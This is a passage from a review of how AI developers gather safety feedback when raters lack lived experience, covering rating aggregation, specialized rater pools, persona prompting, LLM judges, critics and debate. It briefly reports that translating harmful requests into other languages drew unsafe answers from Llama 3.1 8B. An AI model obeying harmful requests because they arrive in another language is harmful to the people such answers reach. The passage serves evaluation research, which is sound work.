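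Other systems preserve disagreement without using raters' group membership. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a model that predicted each rater's labels separately matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels in seven tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead sorts raters into clusters by how much they agree, and reports better results than either approach, with less computation than training a model for every rater. Clustering could reveal an informed minority that nobody had thought to look for, but not a single informed rater, who wouldn't form a cluster. A developer who sees that one cluster flags phone-plan advice also still has to find out why.

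### Asking raters what the others will say

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, a way to find knowledge held by a minority without knowing who has it. Each person gives the answer they think is right and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

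For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so it is chosen as the answer.

In the phone-plan example, 26% of raters call the answer harmful. If raters predicted on average that 15% would do so, "harmful" is surprisingly popular and wins under this rule. "Harmless" loses despite getting 74% of the votes, because raters had expected it to get 85%.

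The 15% can come from sensible guesses. Suppose raters know from past results that 26% of them flag a harmful answer of this kind and 10% flag a harmless one. They also know that a quarter of such answers are harmful. Raters who notice nothing should expect 0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 10% = 14% to flag the answer. Informed raters who see the danger are 75% sure the answer is harmful, so they expect 22% to flag it. The average prediction across all raters is about 15%.

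The rule also works when the answer is harmless. Only 10% of raters then flag it, less than the roughly 14% they predict on average, so the verdict is "harmless". In both cases the average prediction falls between 10% and 26% because no rater is certain which kind of answer it is.

However, the rule fails if informed raters overestimate how much others know. The young men who explained gang language to researchers made this mistake at first. If the informed fifth of raters expect 90% of people to flag the phone-plan answer and the rest expect 13%, the average prediction is about 28%. Only 26% actually flag it, which is below the prediction, so the rule picks "harmless."

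A shared mistake can also be surprisingly popular. Suppose 26% of raters mistake a reclaimed slur for an insult, while the group expects only 15% to object. The rule will call the harmless post harmful. It picks answers that are more common than people expect, and these are correct only if knowledge of the facts explains the difference.

The rule also works poorly with small panels. One flag among five raters is 20%, which is above the predicted 15%, so a single flag would be enough for the rule to classify an answer as dangerous, and it would misclassify 41% of harmless answers. With 100 raters, it would catch about 99% of the dangerous answers and misclassify about 12% of the harmless ones. Most developers can't pay 100 people to rate every answer, but they could do so for a small set of difficult cases and use the results to learn which raters to consult about the rest.

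### Why a judgment counts

The right way to combine ratings also depends on what the developer wants from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help the developer find out whether something is true. In the authority role, they have a right to influence the decision because they represent the public, even if they know no more than anyone else.

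The phone-plan answer raises questions of all three kinds.

| Role | Question for raters | Suitable way to combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the answer fit the company's style? | Follow the raters who best match the developer's own labels |
| Evidence | Could the account holder notice the change and retaliate? | Give more weight to raters who are likely to know |
| Authority | Should a chatbot raise the subject of abuse if the user hasn't? | Give equal votes to a representative sample of the public |

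On the question about retaliation, one informed rater may deserve more weight than four others combined. That weighting would be unfair on the authority question. Survivors' knowledge is a reason for everyone to hear from them before voting, but it doesn't entitle them to extra votes. Coyne allows that minorities might need additional influence in some representative bodies, but that is a matter of fairness, not of who knows more.

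Coyne says a yes-or-no result is usually enough for factual questions, and mentions Condorcet's reasoning in support. That reasoning holds only if the raters are more likely to be right than wrong, so it depends on Coyne's other advice, to prefer raters with relevant expertise. When the fact in question is what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a word offensive, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of raters who object, because a majority vote would hide how divided the community is.

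Developers often mix the roles without saying so. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose raters had to match the researchers' judgments but also reported which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. Requiring agreement treats raters as extensions of the researchers, while asking which speech they can identify treats them as people who may know something the researchers don't. Under the agreement requirement, a rater who did know more could lose points for disagreeing.

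Jury learning can serve more than one role as well. Coyne counts it as an example of authority, but Coyne thinks raters get authority from being a representative sample of the public, and a jury picked by a developer is not one. The moderators who designed juries had mixed motives. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to treat its members' judgments as evidence. Six mentioned past harm to a group or its marginalization, which might justify giving it a say even if its members have no special knowledge about the comment.

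Coyne recommends rating each question separately, with its own raters and its own rule for combining their ratings. A developer could then treat survivors' warnings as decisive on whether the phone-plan answer is dangerous, and still ask the public when a chatbot should bring up abuse. The answers may conflict, for instance if survivors consider a warning essential and the public finds it intrusive. Coyne leaves open whether the developer, experts or the public should then decide which answer matters more.

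## Affected people as raters, testers and reporters

Few developers find survivors and ask for their judgments. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a survey of 44 people who build AI systems and interviews with 16. Most agreed that raters' backgrounds affect the quality of the data, but they usually chose raters by language or location and rarely considered what the raters had lived through. Many hired through outside platforms and knew little about the raters.

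### Recruiting raters for their experience

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested specialized rater pools, groups of raters chosen for how they describe their own identity. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. Applicants had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right, but the researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two groups to avoid dictating the right answers.

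The overall differences in toxicity ratings were small. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool's didn't differ significantly. African American raters had 40% higher odds of seeing a threat but 6% lower odds of seeing an insult.

The pools disagreed much more about particular comments. One commenter pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called that toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did.

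On about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Two groups of five people will sometimes differ that much by chance. The study had only one control pool, so there is no measure of how often two ordinary pools would differ by the same amount.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a model on each pool's labels. Each score below is the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one.

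| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

Neither specialized pool produced the better model on every test. But specialized pools hadn't labelled HateCheck or Civil Comments, so a model could score lower on those tests for having learned something most raters miss.

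In *TIDEs*, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) went further by letting raters add to the written labelling guide as they worked. The lead researcher and four trans or nonbinary raters labelled 3,479 social media posts as transphobic or not. Two people read each post, and they met to settle the 543 cases where they disagreed. One post told women that "males" are biologically incapable of love. It never mentioned trans people, but the raters labelled it transphobic because they knew that some groups use "males" as code for trans women.

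A model trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for two scores from Perspective, the commercial toxicity detector. The improvement seems to come from fewer false alarms. Using its toxicity score with a very low threshold, Perspective apparently caught 91% of the transphobic posts, but 41% of its flags were wrong. The new model caught 74%, and 11% of its flags were wrong. (Lameiro and colleagues list Perspective's precision and recall the other way round, but those figures don't fit its reported accuracy of 63%.)

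The new model had an advantage, though, because it had trained on posts from the same sites and its own raters supplied the ground truth. Nobody trained a second model on outsiders' labels for the same posts, so the improvement may come from the raters' knowledge or simply from training on relevant examples.

Stuttered speech allows a more direct comparison. Sep-28k is a collection of three-second clips from podcasts about stuttering. Its original raters learned the task from written descriptions and sample clips, and apparently didn't stutter. Two researchers who stutter later revised the labels on more than 25% of a sample of 2,621 clips. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) compares the two sets of labels. Across five types of stutter, the original raters had marked 939 stutters that the revision removed and missed 352 that it added. Many of the removed labels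 had been applied to ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone thinking.

The sample favoured clips on which the original raters had all agreed, so if the revised labels are right, the raters' agreement did not prevent these errors.

People who stutter told Tang and colleagues that they listen for a strained voice, a change in breathing, or small sounds from the teeth or vocal cords. Charan, an AI researcher who stutters, said a drawn-out sound is like slowly pushing open a heavy door, while a block, in which the speaker gets stuck, is like bumping again and again into a jammed one.

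Tang and colleagues put such cues into new guidelines but warned raters not to treat them as fixed rules, because people who stutter also disagree with one another. Charan heard a slight block in one recording where Wu, who also stutters, heard only repetition, even after playing it again. When four speakers reviewed labels of their own speech, one, Tatianna, said that what sounded like repetition was how her blocks come out. Another person who stutters couldn't be sure of that from the recording. Wu proposed that reviewers correct one another's labels in turn instead of taking a majority vote.

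Some of the original errors had a simpler cause. A three-second clip often cuts off the words that show whether a pause is natural, so longer clips would help any rater. Kerrigan, a speech therapist who doesn't stutter, noticed that software marks some quiet blocks as silence, so raters skip them.

### Bringing experience to mind

Raters may have relevant experience but not think of it while they work. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested AXLE, a way to bring it to mind. They wrote 30 ambiguous posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. None contained slurs. One read, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." They recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States, and each person rated the ten posts on one subject from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

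The experiment had a 2×2 design, meaning that it varied two things independently. Half of the raters had lived experience of their subject, according to screening questions, and half did not. In each half, 30 people had a guided conversation before rating and 22 did not. The conversation worked like this:

1. The rater read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants.
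2. A language model asked about the rater's own life, basing each question on the previous answer.
3. The model turned the answers into a first-person account, which the rater could reread while judging the posts.

| Average harm rating | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with lived experience, by the screening | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Raters without it | 3.08 | 2.68 |

Overall, the conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). Screening for lived experience made no significant difference (p = .61). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

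The conversation also lowered overall agreement among raters. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066, both close to chance. But in the immigration group, which included more than half of the raters, it rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096.

Munir and colleagues also analysed 240 written explanations from 24 of the raters. About 51% of explanations written after a conversation cited the rater's own experience, identity or familiarity with such talk, compared with 21% of those written without one. Among raters who hadn't passed the screening for lived experience, the share mentioning their background rose from 10% to 48%. They often mentioned a part of it that the screening hadn't asked about, such as social class for posts on gender. Munir and colleagues conclude that a task can lead raters to draw on relevant experience or leave it unused, and that a recruitment form won't capture that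 experience.

The conversation might instead have suggested to raters that they should find harm. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that suggestion would have raised agreement by pushing raters toward the same answer. It could also lower agreement. Suppose four of ten raters call a post "not harmful", four call it "likely not harmful" and two call it "ambiguous". A leading question then moves two raters from each group one step toward "harmful". They now split 2, 4, 2 and 2 across four answers, so they agree less, even though everyone who moved went in the same direction.

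The story at the start could also have affected the ratings by itself, because the control raters didn't read one. The religion story was about a bakery facing a boycott for celebrating a minority's holiday, and ratings of the posts on religion rose from 2.53 to 3.33. In the gender story, people on both sides of a dispute complained of unfair treatment, and ratings hardly changed (2.94 and 2.88). Only 24 people rated each of these subjects, but the pattern is what one would expect if the stories influenced the raters.

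The model also sometimes attributed statements to raters that their answers didn't support. This happened in five of the 12 first-person accounts that the researchers checked.

The screening result is also weak evidence that lived experience makes no difference. For gender, any woman counted as having relevant experience, though some posts were about trans people. In the religion group, five of the 12 raters classed as lacking experience said they had it.

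Even if the conversation did activate real experience, the higher ratings may not be more accurate. Munir and colleagues designed every post to be ambiguous, so the study had no clearly harmless posts that could reveal false alarms. It also had no records of how the posts had affected anyone. A stronger test would include clearly harmless posts and give the control group an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

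Arzberger and colleagues asked people to reflect while rating instead of beforehand. Thirty online workers judged the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They then marked the passages that mattered and explained how their own identity had shaped their view. One worker called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in two languages. The study had no control group, so a second reading alone might have prompted such realizations.

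The workers' explanations also revealed some of their blind spots. One wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. A developer could use such admissions to decide which answers need another reader, although people can only report the blind spots they know about.

### Failures the test never includes

Better raters can't catch a failure that no test question brings out. Suppose a set of questions brings out 20% of the kinds of dangerous advice a chatbot gives, and raters recognize half of those. They would catch 10% of all the kinds. Raters who recognize 90% of what the questions bring out would catch 18%. The original raters would catch 30% if a wider set of questions brought out 60%.

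In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that automated red teaming can search for the harms developers have chosen to look for faster and more cheaply than people can, but that searching harder doesn't reveal harms the developers left out.

Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the problem.

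Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. This shows that an English-only test can miss failures, but not that only people from outside the developer's circle can find them, because software translated the requests and graded the answers. Gaikwad also didn't look for new kinds of harm, since every request came from an existing English list.

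Affected people can help decide which harms and situations go on the list. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, used surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary people to classify the ways language models can harm them. Yoo and colleagues based the scenarios for their depression chatbot on strategies that people with depression had described in earlier research. One strategy was to look for a different therapist after making little progress, which therapists might well have left out if they had written the list.

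### Audits and reports from users

Users can also find failures without an invitation from the developer. In a user-led audit, they decide what to test. Sharon Maxwell did this alone when she questioned Tessa about its "healthy eating habits".

A larger audit began by accident in 2020. Colin Madland, who is white, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter and noticed that the site's automatic preview showed only his face. Other users ran their own tests with pairs of faces. Twitter found a modest bias toward white people and women and largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. In 2021 it offered prizes for finding other harms in the cropping system. Entrants showed that it also favoured young, slim faces, and English text over Arabic, which Twitter's own analysis of race and gender had not covered. Madland wasn't in the group that the system disadvantaged, but he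 was in a position to see what happened to a colleague.

Tools can make audits easier. In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective. Each person rated some comments, and a model predicted how that person would rate many others. The tool then showed where Perspective disagreed with the predictions. The participants found problems that experts had already reported. They also found less familiar ones, such as Perspective missing veiled hostility and wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs. They could only find problems in the comments the tool contained.

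Community red teaming invites members of affected groups to attack a system together. In late 2024, a Singapore government agency held a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. Participants could use stereotypes that a developer elsewhere might never have heard. But the organisers had chosen the subject, so nobody would have been looking for dangerous advice about phone plans. In STAR, the researchers likewise assigned the rules that participants tried to make the model break, which may help explain why insiders did no better than outsiders.

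After release, incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Public databases collect these reports, but Gaikwad cites research showing that the databases draw mostly on English-language news. They therefore include too few reports of harm to marginalized people and people in remote places. Developers who fix reported problems faster will mainly help the people whose problems already get reported.

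News coverage would be a poor way for a developer to learn about the phone-plan advice in any language. A survivor has good reason not to talk to a journalist, and may never connect an argument at home with a warning the chatbot left out. The developer could instead accept private reports in many languages and let advocates submit them for survivors. It would also have to look for related failures, since removing the wording that Monika Ostroff reported didn't stop Tessa from giving diet advice.

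A developer can also ask people to judge advice after they know how it turned out. A user who has just read the phone-plan answer may be pleased with it, but will probably rate it differently after a partner has seen the bill. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed training on this kind of hindsight feedback. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so they had a language model simulate the consequences before collecting the ratings. In tasks such as advising shoppers, chatbots trained this way helped people reach their goals better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

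Hindsight makes up for some of a rater's missing experience, because a rater who sees the argument happen doesn't have to predict it. But if the simulator doesn't account for retaliation, it will simulate a satisfied customer. Using real outcomes avoids this problem, but raters can only see them after someone has taken the risk.

### What participation costs

Affected raters may have to read attacks on people like themselves or recall painful events. During the AXLE conversations, some people described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, one worker became emotional when recalling childhood pressure to assimilate, and others answered in only a word or two, possibly to avoid the subject.

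Lameiro and colleagues met each rater beforehand to explain the risks, encouraged frequent breaks, and let raters stop at any time without penalty. Goyal and colleagues gave raters a chat room and limited comments with high Perspective toxicity scores to 30% of the total. That limit reduces raters' exposure to obvious abuse, but Perspective can miss the veiled hostility these raters are there to recognize.

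Pay varied widely. Goyal and colleagues' contractor promised at least the local minimum wage, and Arzberger and colleagues paid £9 an hour. Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, and Lameiro and colleagues paid 20 US dollars. If a developer hires people for knowledge its other raters lack, there is a good case for paying them as specialists. Reflection also takes time. The median session lasted 51 minutes with the AXLE conversation and 44 minutes without it.

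Recruiting people for their experience usually means someone learns private facts about them. Wang reports that legal and privacy concerns often stop developers from asking. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the raters and hold their identities, so the researchers saw only coded labels. Arzberger and colleagues warn that even without names, a few personal details combined can identify someone. A survivor who still lives with a controlling partner could be in danger if the partner saw an email or payment from a study. A support organisation could recruit survivors through contacts they already consider safe, and give the developer their judgments without their personal details.

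Developers may also treat one person's answer as the view of a whole group. As Táíwò points out, the people who are easiest to consult are often not the worst affected. Even a well-chosen consultant can't report every disagreement within a group. Lameiro and colleagues partly addressed this by marking difficult posts with notes such as "anti-queer" or "uninformed", so that users of the data can decide for themselves.

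It also helps to ask several people. If a third of a group objects to something, as with the story about the blind character making coffee, a developer who asks five randomly chosen members has an 87% chance of hearing the objection, compared with 33% for a developer who asks only one.

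## Using AI models to supply the missing knowledge

Consulting people takes time, and a developer may have thousands of answers to check. AI models work much faster, and their training text very likely includes more first-person accounts of controlling partners, from forums, memoirs and advice columns, than an overseer could read in a lifetime. A developer could show a model the phone-plan answer and ask what might go wrong if the user's partner pays the bill. If the reply mentions retaliation, an ordinary rater learns the fact they were missing.

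A model that has read about a danger may still not mention it. GPT-4o left out the warning about escalation even though the researchers had told it the user was a victim of abuse. Asking the model directly about dangers might work better, but the rater would then have to decide which of its warnings to believe.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hidden danger. A model asked to look for dangers describes a plausible one in 90 of those 100 answers, but also in 405 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 18% of its warnings are correct. A survivor could dismiss many of the false warnings as far-fetched, but a rater without the experience can judge the warnings only by how convincing they sound. The model would still save survivors some work, since they could check 495 answers instead of 1,000 and miss only ten of the dangerous ones.

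### Playing a member of a group

In persona prompting, a developer describes a person to a model and asks it to answer as that person would. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how much such a description could reveal about a person's answers. Across ten sets of ratings on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the recorded facts about the raters, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. Similar facts explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

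Hu and Collier then tried persona prompts with six large models of the time on four of the datasets. Predictions improved modestly on average, but GPT-4's got slightly worse on three of the four. The texts and the facts about the raters together left between 25% and 70% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest that lived experience accounts for some of it. Few datasets record such experience, so personas built from them usually leave it out. A developer could add "has lived with a controlling partner", but the model would still have to predict what such a person notices.

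*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that AI models can supply the missing knowledge. Online text seldom states who wrote it, and a text that mentions "a blind person" may well have a sighted author. A model therefore learns a mix of what outsiders think about blind people and what blind people write about themselves.

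To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023. On a question about what life is like for the group, models playing a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 of 24 for a non-binary person and 23 of 24 for a white person. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view of immigration, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

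The pattern disappeared when the task was judging whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. The study is therefore better evidence against using models to describe a group's experience than against using them to rate messages.

The same researchers found that models flatten groups, meaning the models' answers vary less than real people's. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Suppose 30% of survivors would mention retaliation when asked about a new phone plan, and 70% would mention only the cost. A model that always gave the most typical answer would mention only the cost, however many survivors it played. If the developer asked ten real survivors, there would be a 97% chance that at least one mentioned retaliation. Making the model's word choices more random gave more varied answers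 but didn't fully solve the problem.

Newer models still have trouble with personas. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with those from groups of human raters. Without a persona, the models generally matched white, college-educated raters best. The researchers then asked the models to rate as members of particular groups. Among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, a Black persona moved offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters.

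The models seem to have overestimated how much offence the groups take. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average was 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but a female persona raised the ratings by 0.039. The models also tended to rate comments as too offensive even without a persona, so a shift in the right direction could still make their ratings less accurate. The problem was much weaker for intimacy and absent for politeness.

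More detailed personas don't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of eight recorded traits on five fairly small models. Where personas improved agreement with human raters, one to three traits usually worked best, and full profiles did worse. The comparison favours short profiles, because there are 28 possible pairs of traits but only one full profile, and the best of 28 will look good partly by luck. Even one trait can lower agreement, though. On politeness, naming only the rater's race lowered one model's agreement with human raters from 0.349 to 0.252.

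### Estimating a group's average

A model that imitates individuals badly may still estimate a group's average well. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The ground truth was the percentage among at least 50 members of the group who had rated the comment themselves. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models also estimated the percentage more accurately than people did, including members of the group, who tended to guess too low.

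A model has this advantage because one person's answer is a poor estimate of a group's average. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 0 or 1, so its expected squared error as an estimate of 0.4 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the average of n women's answers, the error is 0.24/n. A model that always answers 60% is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04, and a developer would need to ask six women to match it. With 24 women the error falls to 0.01, but asking the same model 24 times wouldn't improve its estimate.

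These results suggest that a developer can learn what a group thinks without asking its members. Amin and colleagues don't claim that the models have lived experience, and they expect people to remain better for small or very specific groups. But a group's average response is the wrong thing to predict when only a few members know about a danger. If 26% of raters would flag the phone-plan answer, a model that correctly predicts 26% gives the developer no more reason to withdraw the answer than a majority vote would.

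*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that demographic information helps models predict averages more than individual judgments. Models predicted individual raters' judgments with about 59% accuracy whether or not they were given the rater's demographics. When models were given raters' demographics and reasoned about how these might matter, their squared error in estimating the share of all raters who would object fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Individual quirks hide small differences between groups but largely cancel out in an average.

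Some of the improvement may come from averaging yes-or-no predictions. A model without information about the raters will tend to predict the same answer for all of them, which puts its average near 0% or 100%. Any variation between personas moves that average toward the middle, where the true figure often lies. However, the models' direct estimates of how most people would see a text also improved, so averaging probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

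The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Amin and colleagues found that a model's reasoning mode can make its estimates worse, apparently because the model starts to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people will react. In the other study, the researchers prompted the model to reason about the audience. Reasoning may therefore help only when it focuses on the people whose judgment the developer wants to predict.

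### Grading chatbots in place of clinicians

A developer can also have a model grade another model's answers against written criteria. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to test how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One model plays a user with a set level of risk and talks with the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, then grades the conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help.

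In an early trial, the judge was far more lenient than the 15 clinicians who rated the same conversations. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in 57% of comparisons. The developers then revised the criteria, trained the clinicians and ran a larger test on 90 new conversations, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

| Share of ratings | Early trial | 2026 test |
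|---|---|---|
| "Best practice", judge | 88% | 28% |
| "Best practice", clinicians | 46% | 31% |
| Most harmful category, judge | 0% | 22% |
| Most harmful category, clinicians | 7% | 24% |

In the 2026 test, agreement among clinicians (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and the clinicians' majority was 0.81. A majority rating varies less than one person's, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The criteria, rating form, conversations and judge model had all changed since the early trial, so it is unclear which change helped most.

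The four models tested as judges still missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. In 27.5% of the clinicians' remaining disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose the most harmful category.

The judge's agreement with clinicians doesn't show whether patients would agree with its ratings. People with lived experience of suicidal thoughts or mental illness commented on the criteria, but the only human raters were six clinicians who all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. The judge and the clinicians also used the same form. Their agreement shows that a model can apply the form much as a clinician does, but both would miss a danger that the form leaves out.

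For example, the form gives credit for referring a user to a crisis line. Someone who once called such a line and then found police at the door might take the referral as a threat and close the chat. To look for such failures, the developers could ask people who have been suicidal to read the conversations without the form and mark where they would have stopped talking.

The simulated users also limit what the test can show. Clinicians found the way these users communicated only somewhat realistic, and how openly the users talked about suicidal thoughts matched the developers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. The simulation has to accurately portray users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, because Bentley and colleagues regard them as the hardest cases.

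### Critics that point out flaws

A model can also act as a critic, describing flaws and leaving the judgment to a person. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that raters noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. Those raters could check each criticism against the original text, but a rater who reads a warning about retaliation has no such text to check it against.

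People with the relevant experience can check such warnings. In a study of ableist language by Smith and colleagues, GPT-4o marked ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers combined disabled people's comments on the same stories into a second set of notes. Another 106 disabled people then judged both sets, believing that a model had written both. They agreed with each set about equally, 72.3% of the time on average, but 43.9% preferred the model's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the human ones.

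This is good evidence that a model can explain such failures in a way that affected people accept, but weaker evidence that it finds them as well as those people do. Participants judged the phrases that each set had marked, so nobody counted what either set had missed. Pilot readers had also checked that each story contained ableism, so there were no harmless stories to test how often the model raised false alarms.

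The comparison also put the disabled writers at a disadvantage. They were told to sound objective and leave out personal anecdotes. GPT-4o also drafted the summaries of their explanations, which the researchers then edited. Readers liked the model's clear and consistent style but valued the human notes for their emotional depth and cultural grounding.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

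In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about the short stories in QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues had also used. Each debate worked like this:

1. Two copies of a model read the story. One had to defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one.
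2. They argued over several rounds and could quote the story.
3. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine.
4. The judge, who couldn't read the story, saw the arguments and quotations and chose an answer.

With debate, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. When the judges were weaker models, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

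Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader test the same year, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on nine tasks of 128 questions each. On every task, debate beat a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

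These results suggest that debate worked largely by passing on information from the hidden text. An earlier experiment supports this. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people who hadn't read the whole story one written argument for each of two answers. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but selected passages from the story did. Parrish's participants read only one argument per side, so longer exchanges may still help in ways her experiment didn't test.

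Later work has made debate look more promising. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to win debates about QuALITY stories made the judges more accurate, while training a single adviser to be persuasive did not. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, some of whom began with false beliefs about it. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points over a single adviser, with gains of about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics. Rahman's judges resemble raters with an experience gap more closely than Khan's do, because they already had opinions, some of them wrong. But debaters can draw on published research about COVID-19, while the danger in the phone plan depends on what happens in people's homes.

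### When the evidence is someone's experience

In the QuALITY debates, the story determines what happened in it, so a genuine quotation is true by definition. Suppose a debater argues against the phone-plan answer by quoting a forum post in which a woman says her husband hit her after he saw the new bill. A program can confirm that the post exists, but not that the woman is telling the truth, that such violence is common or that it is likely for this user. The other debater could reply with an equally genuine quotation from someone who changed plans without any trouble.

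A developer would need other evidence for each of these points to replace the quotation check. A support organisation that knows its members could collect their accounts with permission and vouch for the accounts, and debaters could be restricted to quoting from that collection. Helpline records could show how often a change to a phone account comes before an assault, though they would miss people who never called. Neither source could show what a particular partner will do, so the debate might end with a question to the user about who can see the phone bill.

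Survivors could also settle the remaining disputes. If the debaters agree that an account holder can see the change but disagree about whether retaliation is likely, a survivor or an advocate would need to answer only the second question. That would take much less time than rating every answer. The judge would still have to trust their answer, but would know which claim depends on it.

Debate doesn't help, however, if neither debater mentions the danger. People who had read the stories wrote the questions in QuALITY, so the questions already pointed to something that mattered. But nobody may think to ask whether a phone bill can start a fight. Two copies of one model are also likely to overlook the same things, and a debater told to defend the phone-plan answer has no reason to bring up its worst flaw.

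### What suggestions do to disagreement

When people label text with a model's help, their labels move toward the model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in conversations about vaccines and community problems, with at least five people labeling most passages. Some people worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

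Without suggestions, a majority of five people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested for the vaccine conversations. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%. When the form already highlighted GPT-4's labels, all five chose 38% of them, up from 8%. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident in their work.

The change also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. People working alone found four passages in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

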